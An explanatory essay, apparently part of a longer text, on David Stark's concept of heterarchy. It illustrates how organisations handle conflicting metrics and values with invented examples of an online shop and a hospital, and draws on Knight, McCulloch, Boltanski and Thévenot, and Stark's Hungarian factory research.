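# Heterarchies and plural valuation: how organisations that use analytics decide when their performance metrics conflict

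## Metrics, uncertainty and values without a common scale

A heterarchy is an organisation whose units answer to one another under several standards of value, none ranked above the others. The American sociologist David Stark gave the word this meaning in field studies of a Hungarian factory, a New York web-design firm and a Wall Street trading room. He collected them in *The Sense of Dissonance* (2009), written with Daniel Beunza, Monique Girard and János Lukács. Stark argues that open disagreement over what counts as good work, which he calls friction or dissonance, can help an organisation that cannot foresee what it will need. The idea is relevant to organisations that use analytics, the systematic use of data to guide decisions, because they measure the same decision in several ways and the measurements often conflict.

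An imaginary online shop must choose between two new versions, X and Y, of its recommendation tool, the software that picks the products each visitor sees. In a trial on some visitors, X raises sales more than Y does but lowers customer satisfaction, while Y raises both a little. The sales team trusts revenue per visitor. The service team trusts the score customers give in a short survey after delivery. The legal team counts the items of personal data the tool reads about each customer and wants that number low. The present tool reads the fewest, X reads more, and Y reads the most. The figures are correct and all three teams accept them, but the teams disagree about which figure should decide.

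### Metrics and what they stand for

Revenue per visitor, the survey score and the data count are metrics, which are numbers people use to judge performance. Each expresses an evaluative principle, a standard by which people in an organisation judge what is good, valuable or well done. Here the principles are that the shop should earn money, treat its customers well and respect their privacy. A metric expresses its principle only in part. The survey score covers only the customers who answer, and only how they felt that week. Someone who gave up before buying never receives the survey. The service team could also raise the score without treating anyone better, by sending the survey only after smooth deliveries.

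In a talk recorded in the National Academies' *Measurement in the Social Sciences*, George Bohrnstedt of the American Institutes for Research observed that people arrive at standard measures by negotiation, and that indicators often determine the thing measured instead of just reflecting it. A survey answer reflects a satisfaction that the customer already feels. But if a shop replaces its survey with an index built from delivery time, refund speed and the share of returned goods, its choice of components determines what "satisfaction" means inside the shop. If the index leaves out telephone waiting times, it can rise while callers are angry about the wait.

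How far a number and a value differ depends on the setting. Stark and colleagues point out that "What are you worth?" has a clear answer when somebody applies to a bank for a mortgage. In an art gallery, asking what a picture is worth already suggests that its value might differ from its price.

### Risk and uncertainty

Part of the disagreement in the shop concerns facts that nobody has yet. The economist Frank Knight supplied the standard terms for this problem in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation beforehand, as with dice, or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which they do not know this, usually because the situation is so unusual that no group of similar cases exists. A fire insurer, for example, cannot predict which house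 will burn, but it can set premiums because it knows roughly how many in ten thousand will. It could not price an event that happens only once in this way.

The shop's trial deals with risk. Thousands of fairly similar visitors passed through it, so the analysts can estimate how much people buy under X and under Y, and how far the estimate might be off. They have no comparable group of cases for estimating whether irritated customers will leave over the next two years, or how a regulator will come to see tools that use as much personal data as Y. Knight found that anyone producing for a market must estimate both what the work will yield and what people will want by the time the goods are ready. A trial of a few weeks helps with the first estimate but hardly at all with the second.

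Knight did not treat the boundary between risk and uncertainty as absolute. Even a single manager's judgements show some regularity when taken together, because their errors partly cancel. He also noticed that a person facing one isolated decision turns an opinion into odds and then feels the same way about those odds as about any other probability. This is a hazard for anyone who manages by dashboard, because "a 70 per cent chance that X succeeds" looks the same on a screen whether it rests on ten thousand past cases or on a hunch.

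Stark's case for friction depends on this distinction. His earlier essay, *Ambiguous Assets for Uncertain Environments* (2001), bases the idea of heterarchy on Knight's view that entrepreneurs earn profit by acting where nobody can calculate the outcome. He concedes in the book that dissonance is "an avoidable headache" to an organisation that knows exactly which resources it will need. If the shop cared only about next month's revenue, the trial would settle the matter in favour of X and further argument would waste time. Keeping several standards in use makes sense as a hedge when the shop cannot tell whether its future depends on margins, on loyal customers or on a clean record with regulators. Much of the later dispute therefore depends on how much uncertainty an organisation really faces, which is an empirical question.

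### Commensuration and its limits

Managers who face conflicting metrics usually try to merge them by commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on one common scale. The shop could express satisfaction in money by estimating how much each annoyed customer would have spent in future and subtracting the total from X's extra sales. It could also give each metric a weight and add up the results. Both methods need an exchange rate, such as how many pounds of revenue equal one point of satisfaction, and the data do not contain one until somebody decides what to count. That is why the encyclopedia entry *Heterarchy* (Dekker and Kuchař, 2017) calls commensuration an active process that involves friction.

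The conversion also changes the value being converted, because future spending captures only the part of good treatment that brings in money. If a member of the service team believes the shop owes honest advice even to a customer who will never come back, the calculation gives that belief a value of zero. The lawyers will have a similar complaint when somebody prices privacy at the expected cost of a fine.

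Standards are incommensurable when they have no common scale that all parties accept. The shop can easily write a formula that combines revenue, satisfaction and privacy to rank X and Y, but it may have no formula that the sales, service and legal teams would all regard as fair.

Philosophers often use "incommensurable" in a stronger sense, to describe a fact about the values themselves, whatever people happen to accept. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, remarks that the term covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Andersson and Hsieh (2021), in *Incommensurable Values*, apply "incommensurable" to values, such as liberty and equality, that people cannot reduce to a common measure. They apply "incomparable" to options, such as training as a lawyer or as a philosopher, where neither seems at least as good as the other. People can still compare some options without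 a common measure. On sales and satisfaction alone, Y beats the present tool because it does better on both. Choosing between X and Y is harder because a gain on one metric comes with a loss on the other.

### McCulloch's circle

Stark traces the word "hierarchy" to the theologian known as Dionysius the Areopagite, who ranked the heavenly beings in nine orders, from angels at the bottom to seraphim at the top. "Heterarchy" joins the Greek for "the other" to the Greek for "to rule", and its modern use began in a journal of mathematical biophysics. In *A heterarchy of values determined by the topology of nervous nets*, McCulloch (1945) asked what sort of nervous system could produce the choices that animals and people make. Warren McCulloch was an American psychiatrist and neurophysiologist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things.

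He pictured each aim of an organism as a closed circuit of nerve cells. To choose one act over another is for one circuit to inhibit the other. If the aims form a ranking, with one preferred to all the rest, a draughtsman can draw the whole network on flat paper without any lines crossing. McCulloch called this arrangement a hierarchy of values, and he noted what it takes for granted: that values are "magnitudes of some one kind", like lengths or weights. Then he considered an organism that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose that a single score, *s*, could reproduce these choices, with the preferred option always scoring higher:

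1. Preferring A to B and B to C requires *s*(A) > *s*(B) and *s*(B) > *s*(C).
2. It follows that *s*(A) > *s*(C).
3. Preferring C to A requires *s*(C) > *s*(A), which contradicts line 2.

No choice of numbers can represent circular preferences. McCulloch believed that such preferences occur, because experiments in aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes had produced them under constant conditions. He could draw the corresponding network of nerve cells only by letting lines cross or by drawing it on the surface of a ring. An organism with just six nerve cells could behave in ways that no theory based on a scale of values could predict. He said that such an organism had a "heterarchy of values" and no highest good.

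The three lines are sound, but they don't support McCulloch's broader conclusion that "for values, there can be no common scale". One circle proves that no single score fits that chooser, but other choosers, or the same one in other matters, may fit a scale. A circle also doesn't prove that the choices are wise. Economists commonly object that someone who holds A will pay a little to swap it for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to swap B for A, ending up with the original option and less money. McCulloch saw the circle as a consistency of a higher order, while economists who make this objection see a fault that a competitor could exploit.

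In an organisation, a circle can arise even though nobody in it prefers in circles. The shop has three options if it may also keep its present tool. Each team ranks them by its own metric:

| Team | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | X | Y | Present tool |
| Service | Y | Present tool | X |
| Legal | Present tool | X | Y |

Each team's preferences are consistent, but when the teams vote on the options two at a time, the shop's preferences form a circle. X beats Y with the votes of sales and legal, Y beats the present tool with sales and service, and the present tool beats X with service and legal. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the votes. If the chair puts X against Y and then the winner against the present tool, the shop keeps the present tool. If the chair starts with Y against the present tool and then puts the winner against X, X wins.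 Stark also sees this connection, and credits McCulloch with anticipating the economist Kenneth Arrow, who later proved that no method of combining several people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once.

Stark took little from the paper beyond the word and the idea that no value ranks above all the others, and he presented both as a metaphor for organisation. He did not use the circuits as evidence, and an organisation can be a heterarchy in his sense without having circular preferences. The social scientist Gunnar Hedlund had already applied the term to multinational corporations in 1986.

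### Accountability, and three kinds of organisation

If the order of the votes can decide which tool the shop uses, someone should be able to ask the chair why the votes came in that order. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Stark notes that "account" means both a ledger entry and a story. A product manager who releases X and says only that revenue rose has given the ledger entry, but the service team or a regulator will also want to know why revenue was the figure that mattered. In most organisations, people owe this explanation to a superior. Stark uses the term "lateral accountability" when they must also give reasons to colleagues in other units.

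People often mistake two other arrangements for heterarchy. One is the flat organisation, which has few managers or none. *Self-managing organizations* (Lee and Edmondson, 2017) studies organisations of this kind, which drop the usual managerial hierarchy and radically decentralise authority. Flatness concerns who may decide and doesn't determine the standard they use. If the shop dismissed all its managers, let every team run itself and judged each team by revenue alone, it would be very flat but have a single standard of value. Some general definitions of heterarchy also cover only authority. Miura's encyclopaedia entry *Heterarchy* defines it as a way of ruling in which no unit dominates, because each may lead the others at one time and follow them at another.

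An organisation with many metrics may still have only one standard. A director can watch forty figures and care about satisfaction and delivery times purely as early signs of revenue, dropping each one when it no longer predicts sales. Alternatively, each department may have its own metric and never have to defend it to the others: sales looks at revenue, the lawyers look at data, and the director settles any clash in private. Stark's idea of rivalry excludes both cases, since units in the first compete under one standard and departments in the second keep their standards separate.

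The shop would be a heterarchy if the service team could object to X because it treats customers badly, and the sales team had to answer that objection on its own terms, without first translating it into lost revenue. The sales team could also object by its own standard, the service team would have to answer in the same way, and there would be no standing rule for whose standard wins. People may still report to a director. Stark wrote that the new organisations were heterarchical partly because they had flattened their hierarchies, but also because they were "the sites of competing and coexisting value systems".

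Contact between standards is essential to heterarchy. When the sociologist Brooke Harrington interviewed Stark in 2010, she compared heterarchy to a layer cake, with the standards as layers and frosting holding them together. Stark found the image too flat and too smooth, because the layers of a cake only lie on top of one another. He preferred polyphony, in which several voices sound at once and need not harmonise.

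## Boltanski and Thévenot's orders of worth, 1983 to 1991

When the online shop's sales team has to answer the service team on the service team's own terms, only some replies will count as reasons. In the 1980s, two French scholars, the sociologist Luc Boltanski and the economist Laurent Thévenot, studied how people in a dispute justify themselves to others who do not share their interests. In *On Justification*, first published in French in 1991, Boltanski and Thévenot (2006) argued that people appeal to a small number of "orders of worth", which are publicly defensible standards of justice, each with its own idea of the common good and its own tests. Stark later built his idea of heterarchy on this theory, as Cloutier, Gond and Leca (2017) recount in *Justification, Evaluation and Critique in the Study of Organizations*.

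The theory starts from an ordinary situation in which people who work or live together realise that something is going wrong, and one of them says so. Unless the quarrel turns violent, both the person complaining and the person criticised have to give reasons. Boltanski and Thévenot (1999) argue in *The Sociology of Critical Capacity* that both must follow the same rules. Nobody can support a complaint with "I don't like your face". A reason is legitimate if the speaker could stand by it in front of anyone. A sales manager who wants version X because it would raise her bonus may admit this to a friend in the team, but she could hardly say it to a customer.

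### The break with Pierre Bourdieu

Boltanski had worked for years as a research assistant to Pierre Bourdieu, the dominant French sociologist of the time. Bourdieu explained what people do largely by dispositions that they acquire over their lives and seldom notice, and he wanted to expose the domination hidden beneath their behaviour. In a published conversation, *Sociology of Critique or Critical Theory?* by Boltanski, Honneth and Celikates (2014), Boltanski objects that this splits a person into one half that is unaware of its motives and another that calculates like a computer, and that it makes the sociologist the only one who sees the truth.

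His own fieldwork had made him doubt this. When he asked associations of French managers how they defined a manager, they told him to read Bourdieu. The people he was studying already used sociology to describe and build up their own group.

Two other studies suggested the same conclusion. In games that Boltanski and Thévenot described in 1983, nurses, salespeople and other professionals sorted people into categories using information about their jobs and social backgrounds. According to Cloutier and colleagues, players from very different occupations agreed on a common classification and defended their choices with principles of justice as well as logic. Boltanski also examined thousands of letters of complaint to the newspaper *Le Monde* and asked a group of people to rate them on a scale from normal to crazy. He concluded that the judges and the letter-writers relied on the same unwritten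 grammar, in which a complaint soon looked insane if nobody else could share the experience behind it.

These studies are good evidence that ordinary people can tell an acceptable complaint from an unacceptable one, but much weaker evidence that good reasons decide the outcome, which might still depend on rank or money. Boltanski and Thévenot deliberately set this problem aside. They wrote that a sociologist must give up the critical stance, "if only temporarily", to understand the principles that people use when they criticise.

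### The six orders

Philosophers at the time disagreed about whether people with different values could settle disputes by argument. Jean-François Lyotard saw many local narratives and no common principle for resolving conflicts between them. Jürgen Habermas thought a shared language made agreement possible. Cloutier and colleagues place Boltanski and Thévenot between the two, because the pair allowed for several principles but only a limited number.

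Boltanski and Thévenot found these principles by moving back and forth between records of real disputes, classic works of political philosophy, and practical handbooks for people who work in companies. They paired a philosopher with a handbook for each order. For the market order they used Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* and, having found no suitable French guide, *What They Don't Teach You at Harvard Business School*. For the civic order they used Rousseau's *Social Contract* and two trade-union manuals, one of them on electing delegates. The industrial order draws on Saint-Simon, the domestic on Bishop Bossuet, the inspired on Augustine, and the order of fame on Hobbes's chapter on honour. Boltanski and Thévenot used philosophers because a philosopher has to spell out what people in a quarrel leave unsaid, and did not suppose that those people had read the books.

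The principles and forms of proof in the table are theirs, and the metrics are illustrations.

| Order | Higher principle | Proof that counts | A metric that expresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Price, set by competition among buyers | Money | Revenue per visitor |
| Industrial | Efficiency and productivity | Measurements and statistics | Parcels packed per hour |
| Civic | The collective interest | Official rules and documents | Turnout in elections for staff delegates |
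| Domestic | Esteem and trust within a chain of personal ties | Spoken testimony, examples, anecdotes | Share of new staff who came by personal recommendation |
| Inspired | Creativity and grace | Emotion | A jury's marks for originality |
| Fame | Renown | Signs of public recognition | Number of followers |

The market and industrial orders are distinct, though people often confuse them because both belong to business. A recommendation tool can have industrial worth because it predicts customers' tastes very accurately, yet have little market worth because it generates few sales.

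The last column also fits some rows better than others. Statistics are the normal proof in an industrial argument, as money is in a market one. But inspired worth does not depend on anyone else's recognition, so even a jury's marks represent it imperfectly. A trusted colleague's recommendation also loses much of its force once somebody counts recommendations. A manager who accepts only numbers as evidence in a meeting therefore favours some orders from the start.

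Earlier sociologists usually assigned values to groups, so that each class or profession had its own. Boltanski and Thévenot assigned them to situations. In one of their examples, an aeronautical engineer designs a laboratory test, discusses with commercial managers how to sell a machine, lunches with a senator and goes to a union meeting, all in one day, and has to argue by a different standard each time. People can also defend the same thing by appealing to different orders. *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres*, an article on technology companies in health care, describes how some people praise the companies' skill with data, an industrial argument, while others praise them for opening medical information to everyone, a civic one.

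Later work has lengthened the list. Boltanski and the sociologist Ève Chiapello added a project order, in which people earn worth by making connections and moving easily from one project to the next. Thévenot and others described a green order, which concerns the environment. According to Schneijderberg's *Socialism Order of Worth and Analytical Adequacy Axiom* (2022), the green order still lacked a philosophical foundation three decades after the first list. *Beyond privacy vs. health*, on the Dutch debate over contact-tracing apps, also mentions a "vitality" order, which concerns health.

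### What a standard needs to qualify

Not every value is an order of worth. Boltanski and Thévenot set six conditions, which Schneijderberg lays out in a table. In plain terms they are:

1. **Common humanity.** Everyone in the community counts equally as a human being, which excludes any standard that treats some people as slaves or subhumans.
2. **Differentiation.** People can be in at least two different states, such as more and less worthy.
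3. **Common dignity.** Everyone has the same potential to reach every state.
4. **Order.** The states form a ranking.
5. **Investment.** A higher state brings benefits, but people have to give something up to reach it.
6. **Common good.** The worth of those at the top also benefits those below them.

The conditions are in tension, since people must be equal and yet ranked. Boltanski and Thévenot reconcile the two by separating persons from the states they are in. Someone may be a poor programmer one year and a good one the next, and is equally human in both. A ranking that fixes people for life cannot satisfy the conditions, and here Boltanski and Thévenot cite the eugenic society that the surgeon Alexis Carrel tried to design.

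The sales manager's bonus also fails as a justification. Only her team would benefit, and the other people in the shop would give something up and get nothing back. Suppose she instead makes a market argument, that X should win because visitors buy more with it and buying shows what people want. Any team could win by the same measure, she has to drop a favourite supplier if customers prefer another, and customers gain from the competition. She still stands to earn her bonus. The conditions limit what she can defend in public, but we cannot tell from them what her real motive is.

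### Tests and two ways to attack them

A test is a procedure or event that settles how much worth a person, thing or decision has by a given standard. Boltanski and Thévenot often call it a "reality test", because it depends on objects as well as words. If somebody complains that the best computer in the office has gone to a programmer who is not the best, colleagues can look at the programs each person has written instead of only trading opinions.

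Boltanski and Thévenot use a school examination to explain how people challenge a test. The examination is mainly industrial because it measures ability. A critic may accept the examination but say that the examiners ran it badly. They may have added up the marks wrongly, or a pupil's accent and elegant jacket may have impressed them, so that family status, which counts in the domestic order, affected a test of ability. Boltanski and Thévenot call this second fault a "shift of worth". The critic wants the same test in a purer form, for instance with anonymous scripts. Organisers of important tests often remove such distractions beforehand, which makes the result harder to challenge.

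A critic can also reject the standard itself. In the same example, police are beating students who are protesting outside for civil rights, and a teacher says that what matters now is solidarity with the protesters, not the examination. Better marking would not satisfy him, because he wants to replace an industrial test with a civic one. The dispute is then between two tests, and people can end it only by returning to a single test or by finding some arrangement between the two.

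### A hospital's waiting-time target

An imaginary hospital promises to treat nine in ten patients within twelve weeks of referral. The standard belongs to the industrial order of worth, and the test is a monthly percentage. This month the hospital reports 92 per cent.

A statistician then finds that clerks restart the clock whenever a patient changes an appointment, that a surgeon moved a friend's mother up the list, and that patients who pay privately go first. Personal ties and money have both entered a test of efficiency. Payment does affect waiting in practice. Schneijderberg cites research on Germany in which doctors earned on average 2.3 times as much for giving the same treatment to a privately insured patient as to a publicly insured one, and privately insured patients waited less on average. The statistician asks for one list and one clock. When the hospital recalculates, the figure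 drops to 84 per cent. The drop is embarrassing, but the target stays in place.

A patients' association objects to the target on civic grounds. It argues that the hospital could reach 90 per cent without manipulating its figures and still leave the same tenth of patients waiting year after year, perhaps those who need an interpreter or have several illnesses at once. Its members want to know whether the written rules give every resident the same right to treatment and whether a patient can appeal, which an improvement from 84 to 95 per cent would not show.

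A family doctor makes a domestic criticism. She has known many of her patients for thirty years and thinks a doctor's personal knowledge should decide who can wait. As proof, she describes a man who never complains and was far more ill than his referral form suggested. The statistician sees this as one anecdote, but in the domestic order an example from a trusted person is proper evidence. Real committees have faced a similar clash. Cloutier and colleagues describe Tiago Moreira's study of groups that write medical guidelines. These groups had to reconcile the technical standards of evidence-based medicine with doctors' wish to protect a personal relationship with each patient.

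The hospital's dispute can end with all sides settling on one order, either by keeping the target with a more accurate count or by replacing it with a civic rule about equal access.

They may also reach a compromise, an arrangement that serves two or more standards without deciding which has priority. The hospital could keep its target, publish the figures separately for each district and group of patients, and reserve one appointment in ten for people whose doctors vouch for them. Nobody explains why it should be one in ten, and any explanation might restart the argument. Boltanski and Thévenot warn that this makes compromises easy to denounce. The statistician can call the reserved appointments favouritism, and the association can complain that a patient's rights now depend on having the right doctor.

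A compromise lasts longer when people build it into objects and institutions, such as a box on the referral form or a standing committee. Small French camembert producers faced pressure to mass-produce their cheese or go under. Cloutier and colleagues report that the conflict ended in a protected label for traditionally made cheese, so buyers could see the compromise on the box.

Or the director could offer the family doctor quick appointments for her patients if she stops writing to the newspapers. Both would gain from this private deal, but neither could defend it to a patient from another practice. Boltanski and Thévenot do not count such an agreement as justified.

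Finally, people may drop the matter. Boltanski and Thévenot found this ending puzzling and common. They connected it with forgiveness, in which people stop adding up who owes what to whom.

### Why agreement on an order reduces uncertainty

Boltanski and Thévenot imagine two drivers who have just collided. One has a sick wife, a son with bad marks and a boss who humiliated him that day. The other has lost his mother, and a publisher has rejected his book. Both have many reasons to be furious. To settle the matter without violence, they have to set aside most of these reasons as private and concentrate on what both recognise as relevant, such as the highway code and the state of the tyres.

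Before they agree on this, neither driver knows which facts the other will accept or how they could compare a worn tyre with a missed signal. Afterwards, each can foresee what the other will treat as a reason, and a test turns the facts into a judgement both can accept. They don't need to like or trust each other, because they can rely on the tyre and the code.

An organisation benefits similarly from a shared standard. If all three teams in the shop accept the market order, they know what a good recommendation tool is, and they can hire, plan and buy without reopening the question. This removes uncertainty about how colleagues will judge, but not the uncertainty about outcomes that Knight described.

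Thévenot had studied this before the book on justification, in work of 1984 on what he calls "investment in form". As he explains in *Enlarging Conceptions of Testing Moments and Critical Theory* (Thévenot), people invest in a form when they take the trouble to establish a standard, qualification, code or method that offers guarantees and eases uncertain relations. Part of the investment is giving up other ways of dealing with one another. The twelve-week target allows hundreds of staff who have never met to work to the same timetable, but the family doctor loses much of her say. Stark departs from the theory here because he thinks an organisation can also benefit from leaving the standards unsettled.

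### Criticisms and later replies

The German philosopher Axel Honneth objected to the idea that six models of justice are equally available in every sphere of life. Cloutier and colleagues confirm that the theory ranks no order above the others in advance. Yet many people would say that ability to pay should matter less in an emergency ward than at an auction. According to Schneijderberg, Thévenot replied that Honneth had misread the book as a theory of social status based on individual merit. This reply addresses a misreading but does not settle the emergency ward case. Boltanski and Thévenot set out to describe people's sense of justice, and they leave it to the people involved to say that a standard is out of place.

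Others have complained that the list is fixed and reflects its French sources. Boltanski and Thévenot never claimed that it was final. In 1999 they wrote that there was nothing magical about the number six, that some orders were fading, and that a green or a "communicative" one might be forming. But if researchers can add an order whenever a case does not fit, no case can count against the theory. Schneijderberg wants researchers to use as many orders as apply and to look for missing ones, and he adds a "socialism" order himself, whose test is solidarity. The six conditions offer some protection against endless additions, because a new order has to satisfy all of them and needs a philosophical text to support it.

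The objection about power goes deeper. Susen (2017), in *Remarks on the Nature of Justification*, points out that people bring unequal resources to an argument, so their justifications of justice always involve power and interests. Field studies support him. Cloutier and colleagues summarise Daniel Nyberg and Christopher Wright's analysis of four public hearings on fracking in Britain, at which market arguments took precedence over others. They also describe Benjamin Taupin and Marc Lenglet's three years of research in an investment firm, where domination worked indirectly, by redefining rules in ways that weakened criticism. In the hospital, the director decides whether the family doctor's story gets on to the agenda at all. Boltanski and Thévenot did not deny that force and deception matter, but they argued that a theory that explained everything by them could not account for people's own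 experience of arguing about justice.

Both men later returned to the subject separately. In *On Critique* (2009), Boltanski distinguished the reality test, which is open to criticism, from a "truth test", a ceremony in which an institution confirms that things are what it calls them. For example, a hospital might unveil a plaque that declares it a centre of excellence. He added an "existential test", which draws on experience that official categories leave out. According to *The institution of critique and the critique of institutions*, Boltanski holds that institutions give people secure meanings and also do them symbolic violence.

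Thévenot thinks Boltanski still looked for domination mainly in official forms. He proposed to enlarge critique by studying less public ways of dealing with the world, which he calls regimes of engagement. Besides public justification, these regimes include carrying out a plan, being at ease in familiar surroundings, and exploring something new. In each regime people rely on certain marks, sometimes without question and sometimes aware of what the marks leave out. A nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse from the way he leaves his breakfast tray. She could not easily defend this judgement in any of the six orders, and she loses something when the hospital recognises only what fits its plan.

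Thévenot calls one form of this oppression "governing by objective objectives". Managers reduce every kind of engagement to a plan, and then reduce the plan to measurable outputs. Critics are at a disadvantage because the policy already defines how its success is measured, so when the patients' association complains, the director can point to the percentage.

This reply gives researchers a way to describe harms that the original theory missed, but Thévenot illustrates it mostly with literature. He uses passages from Pasternak, Bulgakov and Platonov and one of Boltanski's plays, and compares present-day management language with official Soviet language. Only fieldwork in organisations can establish how often a target drives out knowledge like the nurse's.

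## Several economies in one Hungarian factory, 1983 to 1996

In the summer of 1983, after some months in Paris as a guest of Bourdieu, Stark went to Budapest and began to study groups of workers in state-owned factories. He and János Lukács continued for three years. By the autumn of 1986, as Stark (2017) recalls in *For What It's Worth*, he was travelling every couple of weeks between the factories and the Paris seminar of Boltanski and Thévenot, who were writing their book on justification. He believed he had found their several economies in a single factory.

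He wrote about one of the factories, a large rubber works, in a paper called "Work, Worth, and Justice". Bourdieu published it first, in French, as *La valeur du travail et sa rétribution en Hongrie* (1990). Most English readers could not read it until 2009, when it became a chapter of *The Sense of Dissonance*.

### Partnerships after two o'clock

Hungary's communist government ran a planned economy, and its state firms were slow to adapt. From 1982 the authorities let workers in these firms form partnerships, known by the Hungarian initials VGMK. Members could use the firm's machines in the afternoons and at weekends to make goods or provide services, which the firm bought from them under negotiated contracts. Workers used to say that they worked for the firm from six to two, and "from 2 to 6 we work for ourselves". Each group elected its representatives, priced its work and shared out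 the earnings.

Managers and workers were both hedging. Managers gained some freedom from the rules on state property, and workers earned more while keeping the security of a state job.

This was close to an experiment, because the same people used the same machines in the same building under bureaucratic rules until two o'clock and under their own rules afterwards. According to *La valeur du travail et sa rétribution en Hongrie*, the factory's output improved considerably and the partners gained a new income.

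However, the partners came from the elite of the workforce, so the afternoon shift was not a fair sample of the morning one. They also had a reason to work harder in the afternoon, when they divided the earnings themselves, and perhaps to save their strength in the morning. Incentives could explain the whole gain without any theory of friction between values. The factory is better evidence of what happens when people have to settle among themselves what their work is worth.

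### Pricing a job and dividing the money

During the day, the firm settled that question through its payroll. After two o'clock, the partners had to settle it twice, first when they agreed a price with the firm and again when they divided the money.

A price could reflect the hours that the firm's time standards allowed for the job, what an outside workshop would charge, or a favour that a foreman owed the team for getting him out of trouble the month before. These bases give different figures, and a toolmaker presents himself differently depending on which one he argues from, for example as an employee with a grade or as an independent supplier.

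Dividing the money was harder, because the partners differed in ability, training and how much time they could give, and they quarrelled over how to value each contribution. The toolmakers tried to design payment systems that would share the earnings fairly and also confirm each man's sense of who he was. Stark calls these efforts painful and "never entirely successful".

In an invented example of the difficulty, four partners make a mould, and the firm pays them 48,000 forints. A master toolmaker works 20 hours, a lathe operator 40, a young father of four 30, and the elected representative, who negotiated the contract, 10. The father supports a household of six, and the others each support a household of two.

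| Rule | Master toolmaker | Lathe operator | Father of four | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| By hours | 9,600 | 19,200 | 14,400 | 4,800 |
| By hours, with the master's counted double | 16,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| By size of household | 8,000 | 8,000 | 24,000 | 8,000 |

Each partner does best under a different rule, and each can defend his rule without mentioning his own interest. The lathe operator says people should earn according to the hours they work. The master replies that no number of ordinary hours would have made the mould accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre. The father thinks they work evenings so that everyone's family can live decently. The representative argues that there would have been no job without the contract, and that a group that ranks its members will soon break up.

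A vote doesn't settle the question, because if each man votes for the rule that pays him more, equal shares and payment by hours get two votes each. A formula that mixes the rules needs weights, as it did in the online shop, and here anyone who proposes a weight for the master's hours is also saying how much better the master is than his colleagues.

The quarrel was therefore about more than money. A partner could see his share as his colleagues' verdict on him, and feel insulted even by a rule that paid him well enough. Stark used the factory to argue against what he calls "Parsons' Pact", after the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, a division of labour in which economists study value and sociologists study values. He preferred the word "worth" because it covers both the price of a thing and how highly people regard it.

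The setting also kept the dispute going. Someone who thought his grade on the day shift was too low could complain to a superior, who might never have seen him work. In the afternoon he worked alongside the people who set his share, and he helped set theirs. They owed one another reasons for the shares, a direct form of lateral accountability, and the next job, with a different mix of hours and skills, gave everyone another chance to ask for them.

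### Market, redistribution, reciprocity

Stark used three terms from the economic historian Karl Polanyi to classify the principles at work in the factory. In a market, people exchange things at a price. Under redistribution, a centre collects what people produce and allocates it, as the Hungarian state did with the firm's output and wages. Under reciprocity, people help one another, expecting help in return. Only the market is also one of Boltanski and Thévenot's six orders, as Thévenot sharply pointed out when Stark presented the paper in Paris in December 1986.

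These principles were present in the factory before the partnerships. Stark's *Recombinant Property in East European Capitalism* (1996) describes how planning had produced a good deal of unofficial trading. When parts ran short, supervisors had to bargain with informal groups of workers, and managers could meet the plan's targets only through a dense network of personal ties with people in other firms. From 1982, workers could do some of this openly, on paper, and for money.

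The workers used these overlapping economies to their advantage. Stark writes that people may try to change a situation into one where "the scales of valuation will measure in units in which my value is sizable". A toolmaker with an ordinary grade on the firm's payroll might be the only man in the partnership who could finish a difficult mould. If the firm pressed for a lower price, he could talk about what the work would fetch elsewhere. If orders dried up, he still had his state wage, and if a workmate needed help, he could give it for nothing and be owed something in return. Németh (2011), reviewing Stark's book in *Productive Ambiguity*, concludes that when there was no agreement about values, the workers' most promising strategy was to keep operating under all the systems of value at once. They wanted more money, but also a system that gave proper credit for their effort and knowledge.

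Not everyone had this choice. The partnerships created a new inequality between the skilled workers who belonged to them and those who did not. Workers outside the partnerships could be judged only on the scale used in the morning, and the partners did not have to explain to them how the partnerships priced or shared work. The factory fits the definition of a heterarchy fairly well within a partnership, where members had to answer to one another by several standards, but badly between the partners and everybody else.

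The payment disputes also fit poorly with Stark's later claim that friction is productive, because they led to more schemes and more disputes. The workers benefited from being able to move between several economies, not from arguing about them.

Németh goes much further than Stark, concluding from his argument that state socialism was bound to fail because it had no room for political or economic diversity and so could not renew itself. One factory is weak evidence for that claim. It is also hard to reconcile with the bargaining and favours, which suggest that socialist industry had many competing principles but refused to acknowledge most of them.

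### Recombinant property

After the upheavals of 1989, the argument turned to who should own the factories. One camp wanted to privatise state firms quickly. Another thought it safer, if slower, to let new private businesses grow up beside them. Both expected the country to move from one known system, with state ownership and subsidies, to another, with private property and markets. Stark derides this view as a "toggle-switch theory".

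The early figures supported neither camp. Prime Minister József Antall announced that his government would privatise more than half of state property by 1995. Two years later, the director of Hungary's Privatization Research Institute estimated that about 3 per cent of state-owned productive capital had changed hands. The number of registered private businesses had risen sharply, but some had never earned anything, and others existed so that professionals could write off the rent, telephone and heating of their flats. Stark noticed that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic were competing to show the International Monetary Fund the largest private sector. In the years of "building socialism", their governments had competed to report the largest share of state and collective property.

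Stark spent eleven months in Budapest in 1993 and 1994 studying corporate ownership. With László Neumann of Hungary's Institute of Labour Studies, he did field research in six firms, three of them among the twenty largest in the country. This took them back to firms whose partnerships they had studied in the 1980s. Stark also compiled the ownership of the 200 largest corporations and the 25 largest banks. Hungary had no directory of corporate owners, so he and his helpers took shareholders' names from company files in the courts of registry. They added records on some 800 firms under the State Property Agency, and Stark interviewed bankers, ministers' advisers and party leaders.

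Stark found property that was neither clearly public nor clearly private, which he called "recombinant property". Suppose that a state metalworks transfers its best workshop to a new limited company. The metalworks keeps 40 per cent of the shares, its managers buy 30 per cent, and another firm, itself largely owned by the state, takes the remaining 30 per cent. The lathes have not moved, but whether they are now public or private depends on which shareholder one considers and how far back one traces the owners.

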